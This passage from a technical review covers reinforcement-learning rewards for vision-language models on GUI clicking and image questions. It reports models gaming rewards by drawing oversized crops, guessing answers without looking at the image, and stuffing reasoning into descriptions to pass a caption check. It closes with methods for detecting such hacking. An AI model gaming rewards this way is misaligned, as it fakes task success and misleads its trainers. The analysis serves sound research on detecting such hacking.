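| Original | 53.1 | 24.8 |
| Original, with zoom | 63.1 | 26.8 |
| Trained | 62.6 | 34.0 |
| Trained, with zoom | 67.3 | 36.4 |

Zooming raised the original model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro by 10.0 points, about as much as all of this training did. The errors it corrected existed before training, so a bias in GRPO's updates cannot have caused them. After training, zooming added 4.7 points. If training had mostly improved accuracy on large targets, zooming would probably have stayed about as useful. The smaller gain suggests that training also helped with some small targets, though the comparison is indirect because the scores are not split by target size and the training combined two methods.

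The pattern is reversed on UI-Vision, a test on 83 desktop applications, where training added 9.2 points and zooming only 2.0. Most of the errors there probably have little to do with target size.

Some of the trouble also arises after the model has taken in the image. Liu and colleagues measured which parts of the screenshot responded most strongly to the instruction in the middle layers of the network. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the five strongest regions included the target in 93.5% of cases, but the model clicked it in only 53.1%. The model still had to choose among those five regions, so 93.5% is not the rate at which it had found the target. On average across four tests, the single strongest region covered the target in 69.0% of cases at the best layer but only 14.0% at the last layer. Information about the target's location seems to fade before the model writes the coordinates.

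Strengthening the model's attention to the target regions raised accuracy by up to 2.2 points, while strengthening attention to the same number of random image tokens helped little or lowered accuracy. The information therefore affects where the model clicks, but this intervention recovered only a small part of the shortfall.

InnerZoom uses the same information more thoroughly. It takes detailed image features from the regions that respond most strongly and feeds them into several later layers, so it doesn't need to process the screenshot a second time. With the same training data, it scored 66.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 62.6% without the added parts and 67.3% with an ordinary zoom. On UI-Vision it scored 40.2%, compared with 36.4% for the zoom. The first view evidently already contained much of the information that zooming provides.

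Training data can also leave out small targets. *GUI-Spotlight* describes a filter that discards every example whose target covers less than 1% of the image. On a 4K screen, that excludes any target smaller in area than 288 by 288 pixels. The filter would discard even the cancel button from the earlier examples, which covers 0.43% of its small screen.

### Ground-R1's large evidence regions

A model that crops images itself has to choose how much to include. *Ground-R1* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to answer questions about images in two steps. The model first draws a box around the evidence it needs, and a program crops and enlarges that region. The model then answers using both the crop and the original image. For each training question, the model draws four boxes and gives two answers per box, for a total of eight rollouts. The reward depends on the format and the correctness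 of the answer, but not on the accuracy of the box.

Cao and colleagues tracked the training reward separately for boxes that covered less than 10% of the image, 10% to 30%, and more than 30%. (The paper prints the three labels in reverse order.) With ordinary GRPO, large regions consistently received higher rewards than small ones. They conclude that small regions get negative advantages, so the model learns to avoid them. The first version of the paper, from May 2025, did not include this finding or the remedy.

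A large crop might increase the reward because it is more likely to contain the evidence and the reward does not penalize its size. The boxes that grew under the IoU reward at least overlapped their targets better, whereas the reward here is not based on the box at all.

However, the reward curves do not prove that small regions get negative advantages. GRPO computes advantages by comparing rollouts for the same question, but the curves average over many questions. If questions about big, obvious objects are easier and also lead the model to draw big boxes, large regions will have higher average rewards even if box size makes no difference among rollouts for the same question. Comparing the rewards of small and large boxes for the same question would settle this.

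The size classes are also very coarse for screenshots. A target could have more than 2,000 times the area of the 20-pixel icon on the 4K screen and still count as small.

### Scale relative policy optimization

The remedy, scale relative policy optimization or SRPO, sorts the boxes for each question into $K$ bins by their share $a_i$ of the image:

$$s(i) = \min(\lfloor K a_i \rfloor + 1,\ K)$$

With the three bins that Cao and colleagues use, this formula puts the boundaries at one third and two thirds of the image, whereas their measurement puts them at 10% and 30%. A box covering 1% of the image therefore falls in the same bin as a box covering 30%.

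Each rollout's advantage then has two parts:

$$A_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - \mu_{s(i)}}{\sigma_{s(i)}} + \frac{q_{i,j} - \text{mean}(q)}{\text{std}(q)}$$

Here $r_{i,j}$ is the reward for answer $j$ to box $i$, and $\mu_{s(i)}$ and $\sigma_{s(i)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in that box's bin. The second reward, $q$, is 1 for every rollout in the bin with the highest mean reward and 0 for all others.

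Suppose two boxes are in the smallest bin and two in the largest. The small boxes lead to one correct answer out of four and the large boxes to three out of four. All the answers have the right format.

| Rollouts | GRPO | SRPO, within the bin | SRPO, between bins | SRPO, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 small box, correct | +1.00 | +1.73 | −1.00 | +0.73 |
| 3 small boxes, wrong | −1.00 | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.58 |
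| 3 large boxes, correct | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.58 |
| 1 large box, wrong | −1.00 | −1.73 | +1.00 | −0.73 |

The comparison within bins works as intended. A correct answer from a small box gets extra credit because it is rare among small boxes, and the advantages in each bin add up to zero, so neither size gains an edge. But the comparison between bins restores the preference for large boxes. In this example, the advantages of the small boxes add up to −2 under GRPO and −4 under SRPO, so SRPO pushes the model toward large boxes twice as hard as GRPO does.

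It would push just as hard toward small boxes on a question where they did better. If all four boxes fall into one bin, which should happen often with bins this wide, SRPO is the same as GRPO.

The measured results are nevertheless better. The rewards for different sizes moved closer together, and on training images with annotated evidence, the boxes reached a higher IoU than with GRPO, especially after about 600 of the 1,000 steps. Accuracy also improved on V\*Bench, a test about small details in large photographs, and on HR-Bench, which uses 4K and 8K images:

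| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V\*Bench (%) | HR-Bench 4K (%) | HR-Bench 8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 68.2 | 62.7 |
| Reinforcement learning without crops | 80.1 | 71.3 | 67.9 |
| Crops with GRPO | 85.3 | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Crops, comparison within bins only | 81.7 | 71.8 | 68.5 |
| Crops, comparison between bins only | 81.2 | 72.6 | 68.8 |
| Crops with full SRPO | 87.4 | 75.0 | 71.1 |

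SRPO beat GRPO on all nine tests in the paper, though by small margins. Its 2.1-point gain on V\*Bench, which has 191 questions, amounts to four more correct answers. Puzzlingly, each half of SRPO used alone did worse than plain GRPO on all nine tests. If the preference for large regions were the main problem, the within-bin comparison should have helped on its own, because it removes that preference.

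Another possible explanation is that adding two normalised rewards makes the advantages larger, which acts a little like a higher learning rate. In the example above, the mean square of the advantages is 2 under SRPO and 1 under GRPO. A GRPO run with its advantages scaled up to match would test this explanation. The IoU curves remain the best evidence that the crops themselves improved.

### Answering from the crop alone

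A model can answer correctly even when it crops the wrong region, especially if it can still see the whole image. Yang and colleagues checked this on 4,042 questions with annotated evidence. The region was wrong for 36.5% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers and 63.8% of InternVL3-8B's. A reward for correct answers would have reinforced those crops.

They solve this by hiding the original image in the second step, so the model has to answer from the crop. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, correct answers with a wrong region fell from 1,057 to 502, while those with the right region only fell from 1,838 to 1,830. The reward therefore became a better indicator of whether the crop contained the evidence.

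It gives no reason to crop tightly, though. Leaving something out is now riskier, and a crop of the entire image would remove that risk. The check would not reveal this, because it accepts any box that covers more than 30% of the annotated evidence. The pixel limit discourages very large crops somewhat if it also applies to crops, because they would then lose their extra detail.

### Rewards for zooming in

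One way to prevent oversized crops is to fix their size. *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning* (Sarch, Saha and colleagues, 2025) does this in the multi-turn version of its model, ViGoRL. The model outputs a point, and the program returns an enlarged, fixed-size square around it. The model can then select another point or answer.

The reward includes terms for a correct result and a valid format, and adds 0.2 for each point at least 10 pixels from all earlier ones, up to four times. This bonus keeps the model from selecting the same view repeatedly. But it doesn't depend on whether a view was useful, so four points in a line, 10 pixels apart, would get the full 0.8 for almost identical crops.

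The bonus seems to have helped. On V\*Bench, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 81.2% with it and 78.0% without it. A version that never zooms scored 79.1%. These differences are uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals are about ±3 points. A version that drew its own boxes of any size also scored 81.2%. Sarch and colleagues suggest that fixed crops usually show enough, and that the model can use several of them to cover a larger area.

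On ScreenSpot-Pro, zooming raised accuracy from 31.1% to 32.3%. When the researchers first shrank the screenshots to at most 1920 by 1920 pixels, the gain was 2.4 points. If zooming mainly makes up for missing detail, it should help more at lower resolution, as it did here, but both gains are small.

*GUI-Spotlight* lets the model choose among three tools. One cuts out a quarter of the screen, such as the top left. Another searches for a colour and returns a window around the best match, and a third crops any rectangle. The model can apply them one after another before it clicks. The reward has five parts:

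| Part | Weight | Pays for | Effect of cropping more widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.30 | Final click inside the target | None directly |
| Crop | 0.25 | IoU of each free crop with the target | Lowers the reward |
| Quarter | 0.05 | Quarter contains the whole target | Size is fixed |
| Colour | 0.20 | 200 by 200 window covers the target | Size is fixed |
| Format | 0.20 | Valid tool call | None |

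For small targets, the crop and colour rewards give very different scores to the same view. A free crop of 200 by 200 pixels around the 20-pixel icon has an IoU of 0.01, which gives a reward of 0.0025 after weighting. If the colour tool returns the same window, the reward is 0.20, or 80 times as much. The model therefore has nothing to gain from cropping too widely, but it could learn to prefer the colour tool even where a crop would be more reliable. The last training stage partly guards against this with an additional supervised loss on equal numbers of correct examples of each tool.

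Without that supervised loss, the model's tool calls also broke the required syntax more and more often after about 300 steps, and accuracy dropped.

In testing, giving the quarter reward more weight relative to the crop reward substantially improved accuracy. The proposed explanation is that choosing a quarter only requires knowing roughly where the target is. The final weights still favour the crop reward five to one.

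The finished model, which was trained from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, improved on the original's scores from 38.7% to 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, from 18.1% to 23.4% on UI-Vision and from 61.9% to 62.7% on OSWorld-G. It also outperformed the original model run in a simple loop that crops around each click and clicks again, so zooming alone does not explain the gain. The model improved even though its training data had no targets smaller than 1% of the image, probably because after one or two crops, a tiny icon fills as much of the view as an ordinary button does on a full screen.

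### Choosing between low and high resolution

Processing every image at full resolution is wasteful when most questions don't need it. AdaptVision first gives the model the image at half its width and height, which takes a quarter of the visual tokens. The model can then answer directly or request a crop from the original. It has to learn during training when the extra detail justifies the extra tokens.

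Lin and colleagues use two rewards. The outcome reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0.5 for the format, and deducts 0.1 from a correct answer that used a crop. It also deducts 0.1 from a correct direct answer when fewer than 20% of the group's correct answers were direct, because such an answer was probably a lucky guess. The tool reward gives 1 if GPT-4o judges that the crop contains relevant information, minus a penalty for its area:

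$$2 \times \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{area of the crop}}{\text{average area of successful crops in the group}} - 1,\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

The area penalty applies only if the answer is correct and the crop is useful. Assuming that a direct answer earns no tool reward, some typical responses score as follows:

| Response | Outcome reward | Tool reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, correct | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
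| Useful crop of average size, correct | 1.4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Useful crop of twice the average size, correct | 1.4 | −1 | 0.4 |
| Useful crop of twice the average size, wrong | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

If GRPO uses the sum, a correct answer with a useful crop gets a higher reward than a correct direct answer as long as the crop is less than 1.45 times the average size. This holds even on questions the model can answer without a crop, and the 0.1 deduction is far too small to change it. With a larger crop, the model would get a higher reward by answering incorrectly.

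The GRPO training runs went roughly as expected from these numbers. At first, the model almost stopped requesting crops. After about 20 steps, it began requesting them more often, until it did so on every example. Without the tool reward, only the deduction was left, so the model stopped using crops after 10 steps.

Lin and colleagues solved this with decoupled turn policy optimization (DTPO), which calculates a separate advantage for each reward. The tool advantage has a weight of 0.3. For responses with a crop, it applies only to the text that requests the crop, so a good crop no longer reinforces a wrong answer that follows it. DTPO also averages over the request and the answer separately, because a long answer would otherwise dilute the training signal for the short request.

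Normalizing the outcome and tool rewards separately makes the small deduction for cropping effective. Suppose all 16 responses to an easy question are correct, half of them direct and half with a useful crop of average size. Their outcome rewards are 1.5 and 1.4 respectively, and dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1. The tool rewards favour the crop but have a weight of only 0.3, so direct answers end up at +0.7 and crop requests at −0.7. On a question where only the responses with a crop are correct, both rewards favour the crop, and crop requests get +1.3.

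The area penalty compares each crop only with others in the same group, so if every response crops the whole image, none is penalised. Once sizes vary, only the larger crops lose reward, so the average crop size should gradually fall.

The next table compares the methods on nine question-answering tests, with scores and visual tokens relative to the original model at full resolution. The last column shows accuracy on ChartQA, the chart test where low resolution lowered accuracy the most.

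| Method | Visual tokens (%) | Average score (%) | ChartQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 100 | 100 | 79.8 |
| Low resolution only | 25 | 92.1 | 62.9 |
| Optional crops, GRPO | 57 | 96.7 | 73.7 |
| Optional crops, DTPO | 33 | 97.9 | 75.9 |

With DTPO, the model recovered about three quarters of the average loss while using a third of the tokens. It used crops often on charts and rarely on general questions about which objects a picture contains. On MathVerse, a test of maths problems with diagrams, it also used crops often but scored 42.3%, slightly below the original model's 43.1% at low resolution.

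## Answers reached without looking at the image

Yang and colleagues found that models often answer correctly after cropping the wrong part of an image. Sometimes a model doesn't need the image at all. If the reward depends only on the final answer, patterns in the questions can be enough to earn it, and the model may never learn to use the image.

Answering correctly without looking at the image is harder when the answer is a click. A random click would hit the cancel button from the earlier examples about once in 230 attempts, although a model can learn where buttons usually are. Short answers, such as a number or a letter, are much easier to guess, and most of the evidence comes from models that give them. That evidence matters for grounding because many grounding models also write out their reasoning before they give a location, and the reward doesn't check that reasoning either.

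### How a guess gets reinforced

Suppose a model is trained to answer how many people are sitting at a café table, and the answer is "two" for 60% of the photographs. In a group of eight rollouts, the model counts the people four times and writes "two" without using the photograph the other four. Counting gives the right number half the time. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

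| Photograph | Correct counts | Correct guesses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Total for the guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (60%) | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +2.31 |
| Another number (40%) | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −2.31 |

Averaged over all photographs, guessing gains 0.6 × 2.31 − 0.4 × 2.31 = 0.46 and counting loses the same amount, so training makes guessing more likely. This happens because the model counts badly. If it could count correctly three times out of four, guessing would lose 0.33 instead. As the model guesses more, it also gets less practice at counting.

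Once all eight rollouts say "two", every group is uniform, and the rewards can no longer make counting more likely.

Multiple-choice questions produce even more lucky answers. With four options, a model that picks at random gets at least one of eight answers right 90% of the time, and GRPO reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. Huang, Dai and colleagues, in *Boosting MLLM Reasoning with Text-Debiased Hint-GRPO*, removed the options from geometry questions, so that the model had to produce the answer itself. Average accuracy on three geometry tests was 38.6% before training, 39.2% after GRPO with the options and 43.2% after GRPO without them. (These averages follow from the separate test scores. The published averages are more than a point higher.)

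### Training and testing without images

The most direct check is to remove the images from training. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), researchers replaced every training image in a geometry dataset with a plain grey one, then tested the model on real images. A 3-billion-parameter model still improved about half as much as it did when trained on real images, and a 7-billion-parameter model improved nearly four fifths as much.

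Some of this may not come from shortcuts, since a model can also learn the answer format or get better at geometry from the text alone, and both are useful. But separate training runs on grey images also began to fail many of the same questions that the model had previously solved, usually with identical wrong answers, which suggests that the runs had learned the same patterns in the wording. Training on real images doesn't guarantee better vision either. After long training that also updated the vision encoder, the model could get worse at locating and reading things in an image while keeping its benchmark gains.

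*Thinking with Deltas* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 56.3% for a text-only version and 55.8% for ordinary training with images. The half-point difference means little, but one would expect images to improve accuracy.

Models can answer some questions without the image partly because of how the tests are designed. According to *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), removing the image lowered accuracy on some tasks by up to 60 points and barely changed it on others. Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice counting task with a fixed layout. But an unchanged score doesn't always indicate a shortcut, because all three models scored 0% on one task both with and without the image.

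Video models can suddenly start relying on the shortcut during training. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (2026) measures how often a model keeps its answer after a change to the video that should alter the answer. On data unlike the training set, reliance on the shortcut jumped within a narrow range of training steps, at nearly the same point in two runs with different seeds. The café example would produce a similar curve, because guessing spreads fastest when the model guesses in about half of its rollouts.

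Reinforcement learning can also make models use images more. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, studied agents that act over several turns in four environments. Training improved the agents' answers to questions about what they saw and made the language layers attend more to the image, but it hardly changed the vision encoder. Adding a fixed bias towards the image tokens in the untrained model reproduced part of the improvement, so the extra attention probably contributed to it. Guessing may earn these agents little reward because they have to act on their surroundings.

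### Reasoning from an imagined diagram

A model can also reason carefully about a familiar diagram instead of the one it was given. In an example from Huang and colleagues, points A, B and C lie on a circle with centre O, the angle AOB is 110°, and the question asks for the angle ACB. The model answered 55°, half of 110°, which is correct for the usual textbook diagram, where C is on the long arc between A and B. In the actual diagram, C is on the short arc, so the answer is half of the remaining 250°, or 125°.

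They also found that Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy without images rose during GRPO training. They suspect that many training questions describe the whole diagram in words, so the model learns to work from the text. Getting better at geometry would also raise this accuracy, so the rise is weaker evidence than the example.

Their correction works when the model answers, without any further training. The program runs the model with and without the image and compares the scores (logits) that it gives each possible next token:

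$$z_{\text{corrected}} = z_{\text{image}} + \gamma\,(z_{\text{image}} - z_{\text{no image}})$$

In a hypothetical case where each answer is a single token, "55" scores 2.0 and "125" scores 1.5 with the image. Without the image, they score 2.0 and 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.8$, the value used in the experiments, the correction leaves "55" at 2.0 and raises "125" to 2.3, so the model gives the right answer. The correction would have no effect if the image made no difference to the scores, because it can only strengthen visual information that the model already uses at least slightly.

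The correction raised average accuracy on seven geometry tests from 37.6% to 38.6% for Qwen2-VL-7B and from 40.9% to 42.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Most of the method's improvement over GRPO, about four points for each model, came from a separate technique that gives the model the first steps of a correct solution when all its rollouts fail. Too strong a correction lowers accuracy. On one of the tests, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 45.6% without the correction, 46.7% at $\gamma = 0.8$ and 44.7% at $\gamma = 1.6$.

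### Describing the image first

In *Visionary-R1*, Xia, Zang and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent the shortcut during training. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with ordinary GRPO on 273,000 questions from 11 datasets, rewarding correct answers and correct format. The model learned to write short, uninformative reasoning, which was enough for easy training questions but not for harder ones. When the model was asked in a test how many values in a table were below 0.50, its reasoning was only that it needed to count them.

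Visionary-R1 has to describe the image before it reasons and answers. For the table, it listed all eight values and then correctly counted four below 0.50. To encourage useful descriptions, the program gives the description and the question, but not the image, to the language part of the same model. If the resulting answer is right, the model receives a caption reward of 1, which has a weight of 0.1 in the total reward.

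| Training | MathVista | MathVision | MMStar | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 19.1 | 52.4 | 82.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.6 | 7.0 | 61.9 | 80.7 |
| GRPO | 61.8 | 20.3 | 54.3 | 78.6 |
| Visionary-R1 | 69.4 | 24.7 | 66.5 | 84.1 |

In smaller training runs, requiring a description raised scores by 2.7 to 6.2 points over GRPO, and the caption reward added another 1.8 to 2.5 points.

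Much of the benefit also depended on lowering the KL penalty during training. With a constant coefficient of 0.04, the full method scored 60.9% on MathVista after training on charts, only 1.9 points more than GRPO. When the coefficient fell gradually from 0.04 to zero, the full method reached 64.6%, while GRPO rose only slightly, to 59.6%.

Xia and colleagues say that ordinary GRPO led the model to ignore the image, but their evidence is example outputs and scores, with no test on blank images. A model that used the image but wrote too little down could also produce the short reasoning.

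### Exploiting the caption reward

The caption reward can itself be hacked. With a constant KL coefficient of 0.008, the model put brief reasoning where the description belonged and left the reasoning section empty. The instructions for the caption check are meant to prevent this. If the description contains explanations or an answer, the checking model should reply "Hacking Sample", which counts as a wrong answer.

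The caption reward can still do harm despite its low weight of 0.1. If all eight answers to an easy question are correct and well formatted, the caption check alone determines the advantages, which are full-sized, as with the centre bonus for clicks. This is useful if the descriptions that pass are really better, but it rewards any trick that passes the check just as strongly.

The check also never compares the description with the image. In the café example, the model could write "Two people are sitting at a table" without using the photograph. This contains no reasoning, so it should pass the filter, and it would earn the caption reward whenever two was the correct answer. The checking model might also answer "two" from the question alone, even if the description left out the people. Xia and colleagues do not report how often the model invented descriptions, so it is unclear whether this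 weakness in the design matters in practice.

Raising the KL coefficient to a constant 0.04 didn't solve the problem. After about 700 steps, the responses became extremely long and meaningless, and the format and caption rewards collapsed. A coefficient that decreased during training avoided both this collapse and the misplaced reasoning, even though it was below 0.008 for roughly the last 30% of training. A weak penalty therefore seems to be riskiest early in training, before the model consistently writes real descriptions.

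### Tying each reasoning step to a place

For ViGoRL, Sarch and colleagues had the model name the places it was reasoning about. They first used GPT-4o to analyse existing models' reasoning on 300 questions from SAT-2, a spatial reasoning test, and counted how often the models referred to parts of the image. A visual subgoal is an intermediate aim tied to part of the image, such as finding a particular chair. Backtracking means giving up a line of reasoning and returning to an earlier point.

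| Model | Regions | Visual subgoals | Visual checks | Backtracking | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, untrained | 1.44 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GRPO | 1.8 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 48 |
| ViGoRL-3B without coordinates | 1.7 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 58 |
| ViGoRL-3B | 3.5 | 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, untrained | 2.3 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 65 |

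The counts only partly support Sarch and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary GRPO makes ungrounded reasoning worse. GRPO mainly failed to teach habits that the model didn't already have. It eliminated visual subgoals, but the untrained model had set only about 21 in 300 questions and had never backtracked. The numbers of regions and visual checks rose slightly.

In ViGoRL, every reasoning step includes the coordinates of the place it refers to. A 72-billion-parameter model first produced examples of this reasoning through a tree search, which tries several next steps and follows those that lead to correct answers. The search produced about 30,000 examples from 1,500 questions, including some with a wrong start followed by a correction. The smaller model trained on these examples before GRPO began, so it first learned to backtrack by imitation rather than from the reward.

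The trained 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.9% on SAT-2, 12.9 points higher than ordinary GRPO's 50.0%. On BLINK, another test of visual reasoning, it scored 48.5% against 46.5%, a difference within the margin of error of about ±2.3 points for each score. On RoboSpatial, a smaller test on real indoor scenes, ordinary GRPO scored higher, at 69.7% against 67.1%.

Ordinary GRPO was not trained on examples from the larger model, so the fairer comparison is a version of ViGoRL with the same training stages but without coordinates. It scored 58.7% on SAT-2 and 45.4% on BLINK. The coordinates therefore account for about 4 points of the 12.9-point gain on SAT-2 and about 3 points on BLINK. The version without coordinates referred to about as few regions as ordinary GRPO but was ten points more accurate in the analysis of 300 questions, so accuracy can improve without the model referring to more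 regions.

The reward requires the coordinates to be valid but doesn't check whether they match the text. Human judges found that 72.8% of the coordinates pointed to the thing described, but a model could still guess its answer and add plausible coordinates. In the multi-turn version of ViGoRL, the coordinates at least affect what the model sees next, through zoomed-in views.

### The same model without its reasoning

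Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested how much a 7-billion-parameter ViGoRL model needs its written reasoning. They inserted a short, empty thought so that the model would answer at once:

| Test | Base model (%) | ViGoRL with reasoning (%) | ViGoRL without reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3DSRBench | 55.3 | 53.3 | 54.6 |
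| CV-Bench | 78.6 | 82.3 | 83.8 |
| Spatial-MM, objects | 70.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| Spatial-MM, multi-step | 61.2 | 56.0 | 61.2 |
| WhatsUp | 96.9 | 94.4 | 96.7 |

ViGoRL did better without its reasoning on all five tests, and the largest difference was on questions that require several steps. The model kept what it had learned from training on grounded reasoning when it answered directly, so that training may still have been useful. Mehrab and colleagues found something similar with their review step, which helped during training but hardly at all afterwards. However, SpaceR, another model in the comparison, did slightly worse without reasoning on four of the five tests.

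A model's written reasoning may also differ from how it reaches its answer. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model with GRPO, its accuracy rose, but its reasoning contradicted its final answer more often. Adding a reward for agreement between the two fixed this. However, the reasoning can agree with the answer without matching the image.

Text can also override the image. A misleading caption before the question lowered accuracy substantially, and a caption that contained the right answer raised it. Mixing correct and misleading captions and thoughts into the training data made the model much more resistant to wrong captions, but helped less against wrong thoughts at the start of its own reasoning. Combining this mixture with the reward for agreement made training unstable, and the model could collapse into relying on shortcuts.

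### Why more reasoning can mean worse grounding

In GUI-G1, Zhou and colleagues left out written reasoning altogether. They had examined InfiGUI-R1, which does reason first, and found that its accuracy on ScreenSpot fell as its responses got longer, especially for text targets. Accuracy rose with the number of image tokens. Among screenshots with similar numbers of image tokens, it was lower when text made up a larger share of all tokens:

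$$\text{text share} = \frac{\text{instruction} + \text{reasoning}}{\text{image} + \text{instruction} + \text{reasoning}}$$

With 1,176 image tokens, a 20-token instruction and 107 tokens of reasoning, the text share is 9.7%, compared with 1.7% without the reasoning.

These are correlations, and a hard target can cause both long reasoning and a wrong click. Lu and colleagues saw the same decline in accuracy with longer reasoning and attributed it to harder questions. GRPO's length normalisation could also contribute to this correlation by making wrong answers longer.

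Lu and colleagues ran a more informative experiment, which varied the amount of reasoning. They trained a second version of their model, UI-R1-E, in two stages. The first stage rewarded short correct answers and set a smaller length budget for questions the model usually got right. The second stage removed all written reasoning.

| Model | ScreenSpot, length | ScreenSpot (%) | ScreenSpot-Pro, length | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) |
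|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 765 | 65.0 | 755 | 11.8 |
| UI-R1-3B | 469 | 83.3 | 661 | 17.8 |
| UI-R1-E-3B | 114 | 89.2 | 123 | 33.5 |

UI-R1-E was trained on about 2,000 examples and UI-R1 on only 136, so any difference between their results in the table could come from shorter reasoning, more data or both. Lu and colleagues also compared five training schedules of equal length, including one that kept the reasoning throughout. They favour shortening the reasoning first and then removing it, and conclude that reasoning is not critical for simple tasks such as GUI grounding.

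### Losing track of the image

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, interrupted three reasoning models partway through their responses and asked for an immediate answer. On all four tests, accuracy rose with some reasoning, then levelled off or fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend heavily on details in real photographs, accuracy ended more than two points below its peak.

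For one of the models, GPT-5 classified 55% of the errors as mistakes about what the image showed and 33% as mistakes in logic. About a third of the visual mistakes disappeared at some earlier stopping point. That figure probably overstates how much knowledge the model lost, because trying many stopping points gives it many chances to be right by luck. Tripathy and Krishnan's results had the same problem when they picked the best of three boxes.

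Tian and colleagues attribute the decline to visual forgetting, in which the model attends less to the image as its own text grows. To test this, they showed the model the image again at four points during its reasoning. Attention to the image jumped each time, and accuracy ended about 1.5 points higher. This supports their explanation better than the decline in attention alone, because attention may also fall once the model has written down everything it needs from the image.

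*Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) removed the image at different stages of a 72-billion-parameter model's reasoning. Removing it had less effect at later stages. The model may have stopped using the image by then, or it may have already copied the useful facts into its text.

Tian and colleagues reward the model for retaining information from the image, so that it keeps using the image as it reasons. GPT-5 writes true and false statements about each training image without seeing the question. During training, the program interrupts the reasoning at 20 random points and has the model judge whether one of the statements is true. Judgments near the end of the reasoning count up to 4.5 times as much as those at the start.

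An invented description wouldn't help the model, because the program checks the statements against labels based on the image. But very short reasoning would give the model little chance to lose information, so it could raise this reward by hardly reasoning at all. The program therefore gives the reward only when the final answer is correct. The model still has an incentive to be brief on easy questions, where a short response is usually correct.

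Accuracy improved as the number of interruptions increased from zero, which is ordinary GRPO, to 20. The final 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.1% on four general tests, compared with 59.9% for the best earlier model. Its attention to the image still declined, but more slowly. Attention to the image also declines over time in *Remember-R1*, a later model with a similar aim (*Remember-R1*, 2026).

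### When reasoning helps

The results conflict partly because written reasoning helps with some tasks more than others. The instruction "Click the menu icon in the top left corner" already gives the target and its location, so reasoning can only repeat this or introduce a mistake. A question about how several objects relate to one another requires facts from different parts of the image, and writing those facts down can help the model combine them.

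Whether longer reasoning helps also depends on whether the text describes the image. In Visionary-R1, longer responses were associated with higher accuracy, the opposite of what Zhou and colleagues found, but those responses began with a detailed description of the image. The interruption experiments fit this pattern, since the first part of the reasoning helped and the later part, when the model attended less to the image, did not.

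The type of task can't explain everything. ViGoRL did worst with its reasoning on the multi-step questions, where reasoning should have been most useful. On screenshots, reasoning with coordinates was slightly better than reasoning without them. ViGoRL-3B scored 86.5% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 31.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, 2.1 points more on each than an ordinary GRPO model. That model also had to reason in words, so the comparison doesn't show whether reasoning itself helped.

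Models that answer directly do at least as well on screenshots as models that reason first. Starting from the same base model as ViGoRL-3B, UI-R1-E-3B scored 33.5% on ScreenSpot-Pro and GUI-G1-3B scored 37.1%. The three models used different training data and rewards, so the gap doesn't measure how much reasoning hurts. But UI-R1-E-3B trained on only about 2,000 examples, compared with 12,000 for ViGoRL-3B, so a model probably doesn't need to reason in words to find a button.

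## How reward hacking is detected and told apart from noise

Reward rises during training both when a model learns the intended task and when it exploits the reward. The basic test for telling these cases apart compares the reward with an independent measure of the intended goal. If the reward rises while that measure stalls or falls, reward hacking is a likely explanation.

It isn't the only one. A model can also overfit, which raises the reward on training images and does nothing for new ones. Computing the reward on held-out examples as well helps to separate the two:

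| Reward in training | Reward on held-out examples | Independent measure on held-out examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Learning |
| Rises | Rises | Stalls or falls | Reward hacking |
| Rises | Stalls | Stalls | Overfitting, or a shortcut that fails on new images |
| Stalls | Stalls | Stalls | A reward the model almost never earns, or no room to improve |

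The independent measure must be able to detect the suspected fault. IoU, for example, can show that boxes are shrinking under the hit reward, but ScreenSpot accuracy can't. Accuracy may also not be enough in tasks that end in a short answer. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that an answer based on invented details can earn the same reward as a carefully reasoned one. Tests with the image removed or changed can catch some of these invented answers.

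### Warning signs during training

Several quantities take little extra work to log, and most of them revealed a problem in one of the experiments described earlier.

| Quantity | Suspicious change | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted box area divided by target area | Steady drift away from 1 | Boxes of the right size on the wrong object |
| Output length | Sudden growth, or lists of repeated boxes | Short guesses, such as always answering "two" |
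| Accuracy of the first answer, if the model revises | First answers get worse while the measured improvement grows | Good first answers followed by pointless revisions |
| Uniform groups | Groups with only misses stay common on hard examples | Groups that contain a hit only by luck |
| Accuracy by target size | Gains on large targets only | Large targets that are easy to confuse |

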